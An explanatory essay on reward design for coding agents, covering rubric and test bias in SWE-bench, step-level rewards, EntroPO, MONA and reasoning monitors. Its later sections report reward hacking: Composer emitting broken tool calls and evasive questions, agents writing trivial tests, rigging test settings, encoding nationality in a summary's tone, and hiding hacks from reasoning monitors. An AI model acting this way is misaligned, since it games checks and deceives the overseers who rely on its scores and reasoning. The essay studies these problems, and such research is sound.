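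The rubric from the SWE-TRACE example gives 0.4 for reading both A and B, 0.4 for changing both, and 0.2 for testing after the last edit. The fix through C gets half marks on the first two criteria and scores 0.4, less than the 0.6 for the failed run that read both files and repaired only A. SWE-TRACE's reward still ranks every success above every failure, which limits the harm as long as some attempts fail. But suppose all eight attempts succeed, four through B and four through C. If the reward came from the tests alone, every advantage would be zero. With the rubric and γ = 1/2, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.7. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages become +1 and −1, as they would if the rewards were only 0.02 apart. A slight bias towards the reference patch can therefore determine the whole update on tasks the agent already solves reliably.

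### Rubrics that lean towards the known fix

Instead of naming files, a rubric could require that the code that uses the parser still receives dates in a form it can read. Both fixes would then get full marks. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) tested how well rubrics work when an agent is told to write only criteria that any correct implementation could meet. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, the agent explored the repository as it stood before the fix and wrote about ten weighted yes/no criteria. All it knew about the reference patch was the number of lines changed. A second model then judged 7,291 patches from fifteen systems against these rubrics.

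Many of the correct patches did not look like the reference. Gerek and colleagues counted a patch as written differently if it contained less than half of the reference patch's added code. By this measure, 62% of the passing patches were different when they compared exact lines, and 38% were different when they compared short sequences of tokens with the variable names blanked out. The second figure is more meaningful because it ignores renaming.

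When resemblance was measured by tokens, passing patches that resembled the reference scored 0.872 on average, and those that did not scored 0.777. The gap was widest on criteria about which files and functions to change, at 0.793 against 0.680. The rubrics were still useful for passing patches that did not resemble the reference, which outscored failed patches on the same task 76% of the time, compared with 87% for those that did. So a careful instruction reduces the bias but does not remove it. The experiment cannot show whether the model that wrote the rubrics remembered the published fixes or inferred the same location from the code.

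A trainer can also keep several reference patches and score each run against the closest one. Attempts that pass the tests can serve as extra references without extra work. Pooling the relevant files from all the patches into one list would be a mistake. In the date example, the list would be A, B and C, and both fixes would look incomplete because neither needs all three. Even with many references, a route that nobody has tried before gets no credit. Faulty tests can also let incorrect patches in as references.

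### Tests that reject correct fixes

Running the tests avoids comparing a fix with the reference patch only if the tests check behaviour. Suppose one of the four target tests imports a function that the reference patch added to B. The fix through C then fails that test, so its outcome reward drops from 1 to 0 and its RLOO advantage drops from 0.86 to −0.14. Each drop is fifty times as large as SWE-MILE's navigation penalty.

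Such tests are common. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the task left open. In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so many valid fixes fail with an import error.
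- In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that was missing from the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the description covers only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because of these faults and because models had memorized published solutions. The faults favor models that have memorized the original fix, since it contains the details that the task leaves out. For example, the tests for one task from the web framework Django require a new parameter called "edit_only". GPT-5.2 solved the task after stating in its reasoning that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1.

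The 138 tasks were a hard subset, so 59.4% does not estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) covered all 500 tasks. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as overspecified only if both models judged that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On tasks with known answers, this procedure caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks (23%) in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI also found overly strict tests to be among the main faults in SWE-bench Pro, and it has withdrawn its recommendation of that benchmark.

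Among the 30 best public submissions, the average agent solved 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks may simply be harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen test requirements that the task descriptions left open, and then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the target tests. With the loosened tests, 61% passed. As a control, they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference supports the flags, although the same model was both judge and test editor, and a patch that passes a weaker test may still be wrong.

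The leading model scores 97.0% on the same benchmark. It fails at most 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 102 of the 117 flagged ones, even though their descriptions omit details. It evidently produces those details, whether by following the repository's conventions, by guessing or from memory.

Training on such tasks would teach this skill directly. In another Django task, a date field in a web form crashes if a user submits an enormous number. The described task is to stop the crash, but the reference patch returns the text "0-0-0", and the tests require exactly that. Of the fifteen systems in the study by Gerek and colleagues, thirteen extended the existing error handler, which returns the submitted values, and none passed. If one of eight training attempts returned "0-0-0", GRPO would give it an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven sensible repairs −0.38. None of the audits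 examined a training set, but any set that takes its tests from the original code change could have the same fault.

On this task the rubric did better than the tests. The thirteen rejected patches scored between 0.909 and 1.0 on the rubric, and the reference patch scored 0.773.

### Loosening the tests without losing the errors

Writing tests that accept any correct behaviour would help, but a test can also be too weak and let incorrect patches pass. In Aggarwal and Hu's control, most of the patches that slipped through came from five tasks. They inspected a few from each task and found that in four of the five, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

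*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from that benchmark, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

Making tests stricter brings back the original problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to add tests that catch wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified. Its developers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the reference patch, and they had to correct or remove those checks. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. After the corrections, the stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches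 that had passed before. The developers examined 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes. About a fifth of the passing patches that a trainer might add to a list of references may therefore be wrong.

Agents that write their own tests face the same trade-off. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates twelve agent configurations on 619 tasks. The configuration best at rejecting wrong patches accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. A reward based on that configuration's tests would penalize about half of the correct repairs.

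It may be safer to add the missing detail to the task description and leave the tests alone. If the description said that the date field should return "0-0-0", the test would be fair and no weaker. Aggarwal and Hu propose this as future work. For training, a developer could instead drop the flagged tasks, since a training set doesn't need to preserve particular bugs. But that would remove many hard tasks along with the unfair ones, because the flagged share was highest among the tasks that few agents solved.

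### Steps that are useful on only one plan

Even with perfect tests, the value of a step may depend on the agent's plan. Reading B in step 6 is essential if the agent intends to change B and nearly useless if it intends to convert the dates in C. Suppose that reading the right file for the plan adds 0.25 to the chance of success and reading the other file adds nothing. If nine in ten runs change B and the rest convert the dates in C, a scorer that doesn't account for the plan will assign average values of 0.225 to reading B and 0.025 to reading C. An agent following the rarer plan then gets a tenth of the credit it should for reading C, even though its plan requires that step.

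How serious this problem is depends on what information the scorer has. A judge that reads the agent's reasoning may be able to tell which plan the agent is following. A method that groups runs by repository state cannot, because the code is the same whichever file the agent opens next. The data-analysis study behind DataPRM found that general judges mark down steps that fail but give the agent useful information. They could easily also wrongly mark down a step that serves an unfamiliar plan.

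Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-P1*, deal with this by having the agent write its plan at the start. They trained agents to answer questions with a search engine, and scored each run in two ways:

S_own = quality of the plan × (planned steps carried out / steps planned) × (planned steps carried out / actions taken)

S_ref = (reference steps covered / steps in the reference plan) × (reference steps covered / actions taken)

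The reference plan comes from successful runs by a stronger model, and the order of its steps doesn't matter. The reward uses the higher of the two scores, so an agent isn't penalized for departing from the reference plan if it finds a better solution.

In the date example, the reference plan might have four steps: find the parser, repair it, run the tests and adapt B. The agent's plan is the same except that it ends with adapting C. The agent takes eight actions and completes all four steps of its plan. If the plan gets full marks for quality, S_own = 1 × 4/4 × 4/8 = 0.50. The run covers three steps of the reference plan, so S_ref = 3/4 × 3/8 ≈ 0.28. The agent receives 0.50, the same score it would have received for the fix through B.

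With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method averaged 47.3% across seven sets of questions. It averaged 44.2% without the score for the agent's own plan and 42.0% without the reference plan. The reference plan evidently provides a lot of useful information even though it favours one route, which is a reason to add alternatives rather than discard it. The agent's own plan is a weak standard if the agent can choose an easy one, so the method depends on a language model to rate the plan's quality. A coding agent also often cannot name its steps in advance, as with file B in the date example.

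Yang and colleagues similarly instruct the analyst model, in their rules for TASPO's advice, to record valid alternative paths and not to turn one successful run into a mandatory plan. A trainer could go further and compare steps only between runs that follow the same plan, such as runs that edit the same files, but this leaves fewer runs to compare. If two of eight attempts succeed, one through B and one through C, neither has another success on its own plan to compare with. A failed run may also have stopped before its plan became clear. Comparison within plans therefore suits tasks with dozens of attempts better than tasks with the usual eight or sixteen.

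### How training narrows the range of solutions

An agent can end up using only one of two routes even when the labels treat them equally. Suppose the agent fixes the date bug through B in 45% of its runs and through C in 5%, and fails in the other half. The tests accept both fixes. In the simplified model with one adjustable score (logit) per route, the policy gradient raises each score by the route's probability times its advantage. The success rate is 0.5, so a success has an advantage of 0.5. B's score rises by 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 and C's by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. After one update with a learning rate of 1, the ratio of B to C goes from 9:1 to about 11:1, because the agent samples B more often.

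DPO's theoretical optimum does not have this flaw. It changes the probabilities of two runs with the same reward by the same factor, so the ratio stays at the starting model's 9:1. In practice, training may still narrow the model further, because the preferred runs in the data may come mostly from the common route and training on a limited number of pairs doesn't reach the optimum.

A narrow range matters most when the agent can make several attempts at a bug and submit the best one. Sixteen attempts that all take the same wrong turn are worth little more than one. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, therefore add a term for variety to the training objective. Their method, EntroPO, looks for the policy that maximises

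E[r] − γ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ H(π)

The first two terms are the reward and the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. H(π) = −Σ π log π is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more runs. Both the penalty and the entropy contain the sum of π log π, so the two can be combined. With ζ = γ + λ, the objective becomes

E[r] − ζ Σ π log π + γ Σ π log π_ref

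and the policy that maximises it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(γ/ζ) × exp(r(x, y) / ζ) / Z(x)

This optimum differs in form from DPO's only in the exponent γ/ζ on the original probability. Whenever λ is positive, the exponent is less than 1, which brings unequal probabilities closer together.

The loss for a pair of runs follows in the same way as for DPO. It is −log σ(m), with

m = ζ Σ log [ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | hₜ)^(γ/ζ) ] over the preferred run − the same sum over the rejected run

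The sums cover every action in the two runs. When λ = 0, the exponent is 1 and the formula is ordinary DPO for multi-step runs. Yu and colleagues also derive a KTO version, which uses the same modified log ratio in the loss for single runs marked good or bad.

For two correct routes, the reward factor cancels and the new ratio is the old one raised to the power γ/ζ. With an exponent of one half, 9:1 becomes √9 = 3:1. But the experiments used γ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.11, an exponent of about 0.91, which only reduces 9:1 to 7.4:1. The table shows the effect on the rarer route:

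| Exponent | Ratio of B to C | Share of correct runs through C | Chance that 16 correct runs include C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 9:1 | 10% | 81% |
| 0.91 (EntroPO as tested) | 7.4:1 | 12% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 3:1 | 25% | 99% |

The method's formula promotes variety among wrong solutions as well as correct ones, although Yu and colleagues argue that it does so specifically among correct ones. The ratio between two wrong routes with equal rewards also moves from 9:1 to 7.4:1. A separate factor, exp(r/ζ), favours correct runs. With ζ = 0.11, it multiplies the weight of a successful run by about 8,900 relative to a failed one.

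Adding more entropy weakens that protection. With γ still at 0.1, an exponent of one half gives ζ = 0.2, and the factor falls to 148. Failures are also usually more varied than successes, and the exponent shifts probability towards outcomes that are spread over many different runs. Suppose that each correct route for the agent above is a single run, and that its failures are spread evenly over a million different runs. At an exponent of one half, the optimal policy would fail 84% of the time, compared with 50% for the starting model. At the exponent used in the experiments, it would fail less than 0.1% of the time. This example exaggerates the effect, since correct routes also have many variants, but it shows why the entropy term has to stay small.

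### EntroPO with one attempt and with sixteen

Yu and colleagues first trained each model to imitate successful runs by GLM-4.5, then trained it on runs labelled by tests, from a collection of 4,578 tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each bug. A selector dropped unfinished runs, runs that broke regression tests, and runs that a trained judge rated less than 1% likely to be correct, then chose the remaining run with the most steps. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with the KTO version, averaged over three evaluation runs. The DPO version's scores were all within two points of these.

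| Model | Before training | After imitation | EntroPO, one attempt | EntroPO, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 51.4 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 58.7 |

Neither gain proves that the entropy term helped, because preference training without it could also improve on imitation, and almost any agent does better with 16 attempts and a decent selector. Yu and colleagues tested the term more directly by comparing EntroPO with the ordinary multi-step versions of DPO and KTO on the 30B model. EntroPO did better with one attempt, and its lead grew with the number of attempts, as the theory predicts. Making the ordinary KTO model's choices more random at run time, by raising the temperature, did not produce the same benefit, and temperatures above 0.9 lowered its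 score.

The evidence for greater variety is less direct. Yu and colleagues took ten runs on each bug, used a language model to convert each run into a vector, and measured how similar the vectors were. The average cosine similarity was 0.913 for ordinary DPO and 0.864 for EntroPO's version. For KTO, the corresponding figures were 0.905 and 0.872. EntroPO's runs were more varied, but the measurement mixes successes with failures and doesn't separate runs that found different repairs from runs that reached the same repair in different ways. Counting the distinct correct patches for each bug would test the claim better.

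### When one correct fix is better than another

Some bias towards the developers' fix is reasonable. The repair through C leaves the library with two date forms and code to translate between them, which everyone who later works on the parser has to know about. A reviewer might reasonably reject the patch and ask for a change to B, even though all 204 tests pass. The developers' fix has already been through such a review, so similarity to it is some evidence of quality that the tests don't provide.

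But this information is crude. The developers may have chosen B because it was the file they knew best, and a fix can change the same files as the reference and still be harder to read. Merged patches can also fall short of a reviewer's standards. On the rubrics of Gerek and colleagues, which estimate what a maintainer of the repository would require, the reference patches averaged only 0.814, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5. Some of those low scores reflect faults in the rubrics or the judging, but the researchers could not determine how many.

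If a developer wants patches that are easy to maintain, it makes more sense to score maintainability directly, with criteria such as leaving public interfaces unchanged, avoiding duplicate logic and keeping the change small. An agent could then still learn to repair the bug through C, and would lose credit for the translation layer rather than for failing to open B. The developer can also apply the preference only when the agent chooses its final patch. An agent that tries both routes and submits the cleaner patch gives the reviewer what they want, and can still use the second route on bugs where the first fails.

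## How agents game step feedback, and what it means for oversight

Scoring maintainability directly gives the agent something new to exploit. If short functions are scored as simple, an agent can raise its score by splitting its code into pieces too small to make sense on their own. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give this as an example of reward hacking, or raising a score without doing what its designers wanted, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

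More frequent feedback creates more chances to reward an agent by mistake. If one judgement in a thousand is wrong in the agent's favour, judging only the 9,600 finished runs in SWE-MILE's bug-fixing experiment produces about 10 undeserved rewards, while judging every step produces about 455. If the mistakes have a common cause, such as a judge that overrates a certain kind of command, training makes the agent use such commands more often, and the mistakes become more frequent.

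*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, blames sparse feedback instead, because a reward for the final state leaves the steps before it unconstrained. Both arguments can be right, since step checks prevent some undeserved passes at the end but add ways to get undeserved credit earlier. Whether step checks help depends on whether they are easier to fool than the final check.

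### Collecting rewards without finishing

In the clearest case, an agent that Sun and colleagues trained with direct addition repeated a text search until its steps ran out. On another benchmark, kBench-50, the same training cut the share of runs with any submission from 22% to zero. Rewarding the difference between potentials removes the reward for repeating a loop, but many step scores are not calculated this way.

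*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, describes a remedy for process reward models, which is to credit a step with the minimum of the future step rewards instead of their sum. In the date example, the 40-step failure that totaled 2.00 would get only 0.05, however long it continued. But one low score also reduces the credit of every step before it, so the agent does best by avoiding any step that might score badly.

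### Avoiding steps that might be penalised

Cursor ran into this problem while training Composer on live use. It released a version of the model to users, turned their responses into rewards, and updated the model as often as every five hours. Each update had to pass benchmarks before release. In a live comparison with Composer 1.5, a predecessor of Composer 2.5, this training increased the rate at which edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

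Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by emitting an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping invalid calls as negative examples, but they don't explain how they noticed the problem.

A model can learn to make more broken calls even when the trainer discards every example of them. One likely mechanism is that penalising real attempts leaves more probability for everything else. Suppose that on a hard request, the model makes a real attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time, and that real attempts have an average advantage of −0.5. In the simplified model with one logit per option and a learning rate of 1, one update that discards the broken calls raises their share from 10% to 10.8%. If they instead count as failures with an advantage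 of −1, their share falls to 9.2%. A baseline from several attempts at the same request would remove most of the upward pressure on broken calls, but a live user usually makes a request only once.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions where it would otherwise have made a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a response without an edit could not be penalised for bad code. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the rate of edits was falling steeply, and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

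Needless questions were harder to fix than the broken calls, because asking is sometimes the right response. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. Asking then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that the user keeps the edit is below one half, whether or not the request was ambiguous. A flat penalty on questions would lower that threshold, but it would also teach the agent to guess when it ought to ask. The shopping agent had a similar incentive. Its purchases usually scored badly, so it learned to browse more and buy less.

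Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch because real users object when their work doesn't get done, whereas in a simulation cheating just appears as a higher score. That is only partly reassuring. The broken calls went unpunished because Cursor's own data processing removed the evidence. Users also object only to what they notice. Cursor usually receives their feedback within an hour of an edit, but an error like the changed date format in step 4 could take much longer to surface.

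### Writing what the judge likes

An agent can also learn to produce whatever a judge rates highly. In AgentPRM, the scorer's ratings kept rising while the agent's success rate fell. The survey on modular reinforcement learning warns that step rewards can teach a model to imitate rigorous reasoning by inserting transition words and logical markers. The equivalent for a tool-using agent is to make the calls a procedure requires but ignore their results.

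*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward designed to limit this kind of gaming. The method divides a coding run into stages and checks whether each stage met its goals, partly with a judging model. If one goal is to keep fixing and retrying after a failure, the agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. Simple programs therefore look for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. These checks only subtract reward, so an agent can't earn any by passing them.

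The method also limits the judge's influence. The final result and each stage score either 1 or −1, but Wang and colleagues multiply the stage score by 0.5 in successful runs and 0.2 in failed ones before adding it to the final result. A failed stage in a successful run therefore gets 0.5, and a good stage in a failed run gets −0.8. A step caught by a pattern check gets −1 or less, even in a successful run. Outside the planning phase, where they always apply, stage scores are used only when no attempt at a task succeeds or at least 75% do. The date bug had two successes in eight attempts, so the method would use only the final result for its other phases.

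This setup is weakest when every run in a group fails. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the small weight on the judge's scores, as it does with SWE-TRACE's rubric, so the judge has the most influence on tasks where there is no successful run to check its scores against. The pattern checks still apply, but they catch only tricks that someone has already listed.

### The safety case for process supervision

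Most methods for coding agents use step feedback to learn from fewer runs. Some safety researchers want it because training on outcomes reinforces anything that raises the final score, including strategies that nobody understands and that only appear to work. If people instead approve each step because they can see how it helps, the agent gains nothing from a plan whose only merit is a high final score. The argument is strongest for work that no test can verify, such as a design that has to remain sound for ten years, and for agents that can influence their own evaluation.

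Suppose an agent working on the date bug moves the library's test settings into a new file, which looks like tidying. Ten steps later it edits that file so that the test tool reports every failure as a pass. If the final check uses those settings, the run gets a reward of 1 and outcome training reinforces both edits. Rerunning the agent from just before and just after the first edit would also give that edit a positive label, because it made a pass more likely. A reviewer who judges each action on its merits has no reason to reward the first edit as progress on the bug, and has a fair chance of objecting to the second.

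In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define a multi-step reward hack as one that needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. They trace training on approval to Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents". They also argue that step rewards alone don't protect against these hacks. If ordinary reinforcement learning still passes the final reward back to earlier steps, the agent learns a process that both looks good and achieves a high score, which may include a well-disguised hack.

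### How MONA works

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes the quantity that training maximises when the agent chooses an action at step t:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the run. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence only the immediate state, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward.

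They tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on short Python problems, using 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored each test for being valid and correct, but ignored whether the tests covered the whole problem. The score for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, and it counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. With invented pass rates, and leaving out small penalties for formatting and length, the credit for writing the tests looks like this:

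| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Share its program then passes | Credit with ordinary reinforcement learning | Credit with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests, and in the experiment the model learned to write them. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The experiment scored both methods the same way and ran training ten times for each. MONA avoided the problem without anyone having to notice that the tests were too easy.

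As the table shows, MONA removes the incentive to write trivial tests but doesn't add one to write thorough tests, which would require an overseer who also scores coverage. The experiment was also artificial because Gemini already solved such problems well, so the instructions told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to hacking, while the MONA agent learned nothing new.

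MONA also cannot prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the same experiment, the model could have written a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

### The cost in capability

An agent trained with MONA generally achieves less measured reward than one trained to maximise the whole sum. Some of the lost reward comes from hacks, but some comes from good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and only later understood its strength. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

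A trainer can compromise between optimising each step alone and optimising the whole episode by passing back rewards from only the next few steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can score twice. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to learn this trick. When the approval was less accurate, the agent also had to optimise over more steps to do the task well. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without hacking, but nobody has measured which horizons do so for a coding agent that takes a hundred steps.

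### Why most coding methods don't inherit the argument

Methods for coding agents mostly try to trace the final result back to the right steps more precisely, while MONA stops the final result from reaching earlier steps at all. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of setting the approval by how much they depend on what actually happens after the action. Four of their six levels compare with agent-training methods as follows, from safest to least safe:

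| How the trainer sets the approval | Closest existing method |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help it carry out its own plan | None of the methods above |
| The overseer predicts the action's usefulness without seeing what follows | Huang and colleagues' judge, when it picks an action before any of them runs |
| The agent finishes the run in a simulator and the result sets the approval | CRR, ProVer and CSO |
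| The trainer repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning on the full run | GRPO, GiGPO and RTMC |

For a coding agent, the sandbox is both the simulator and the training environment, so the last two rows differ little. SWE-MILE's test scores also depend on observed consequences, and it applies its outcome advantage to every step. Even Huang and colleagues' judge could read the reference patch, and their training data included only runs that passed the tests.

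Step rewards can also depend on the final outcome in agent tasks other than coding. *RSPO* (2026) lists several ways to build step rewards for agents, including one that divides the final reward among the steps and one that estimates step values by sampling. *PAIR* (2026) adds methods that compare sibling runs in a tree. Methods that use a language model as the judge can depend on outcomes too, since DM-PRM's judge reads whether the run succeeded before it scores the steps.

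Farquhar and colleagues showed that this dependence can cause hacking to return. An agent summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a decision was then made from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to encode the nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when a judge scored the summary itself. When a frozen copy of the model made the decision and the approval depended on whether that decision was correct, the agent learned to encode the nationality again. CRR, ProVer and CSO set their labels in much the same way.

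Outcome-based step labels can still be useful. For a small bug with good tests, the outcome is the best information available, and ignoring it would waste a lot of compute. But the fact that these methods reward steps is not enough reason to call them safer.

### Judging actions and judging reasoning

A trainer can reward or penalise the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. One reason to judge the reasoning is that it often reveals a hack before the code does. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of stronger models such as o3-mini on coding tasks. This could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents under light optimisation, but with enough pressure models learn to hide their intent. Zvi concludes in *The Most Forbidden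 Technique* that developers should train on the final output and never on the reasoning they rely on to detect misbehaviour.

Google produced a later example by accident. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe Google's approach to the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

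If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On that reading, the penalty changed how the model wrote about hacks much more than whether it hacked. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which points to the penalty as the cause. The run was small and did not feed into a released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

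*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) adds that Gemini models tend to have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do. A penalty might therefore affect Gemini models more, since a model must be able to alter its reasoning to hide something there.

The safest arrangement for a coding agent is to score the command, the edit and their results, and leave the reasoning unscored for use in monitoring. Wu and colleagues did something close to this when they showed their judge the actions but not the reasoning, whereas MiniMax includes well-structured reasoning in its process reward. Training still affects unscored reasoning, because rewarding a successful action also reinforces the reasoning tokens that led to it. Concealment can also arise without a direct penalty. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded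 mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information in its tone.

### When the agent knows more than its overseer

Approval works only if the overseer can recognise a good step. The usual defence is that judging a plan is easier than producing one, and there is some evidence for this in code. Huang and colleagues' judge improved an agent that was better at the task than the judge was, and GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model. But the judge had the reference patch, and GPT-4o was looking for signs of cheating, which is easier than estimating how much an unfamiliar design decision will help.

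Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can do at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the expert's expected reward after each action, so an overseer does not have to limit the agent to imitation. However, the proof assumes accurate estimates in every situation, including those the expert would never have reached, where a highly skilled agent is most likely to need approval.

Smaller steps are easier to judge, but they can hide a fault that only appears when the steps are combined. The half-right edit to A looks sensible until a test exposes the failure in B. Showing the overseer the result would correct that judgement, and other researchers have proposed giving feedback once the outcome is known to stop models from flattering users. But the same information could also lead the overseer to approve a multi-step hack because it succeeded. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to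 keep approval independent of results and improve the overseer with other tools.

Those tools have their own problems. An agent could explain each action before the overseer scores it, but this makes it easier to win approval with a persuasive explanation. The overseer could also delegate the prediction to a research team or a betting market. But in the loan example, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and raise the approval without telling the overseer why.

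For bug-fixing today, human effort is often better spent on improving the final tests, because adding a missing test is easier than reviewing a hundred steps. This argument is less convincing if the agent can influence the tests or produce failures that reviewers do not recognise. MONA offers no complete guarantee in that case either. Ngo, for example, has objected that a model trained on short horizons could still learn to pursue long plans of its own.

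Farquhar and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that current systems probably did not need MONA, because developers could still detect and repair most reward hacks. They recommended that developers improve their monitoring first. Composer's broken tool calls and evasive questions were repairable hacks, since Cursor could correct the reward once it knew what the model was doing.
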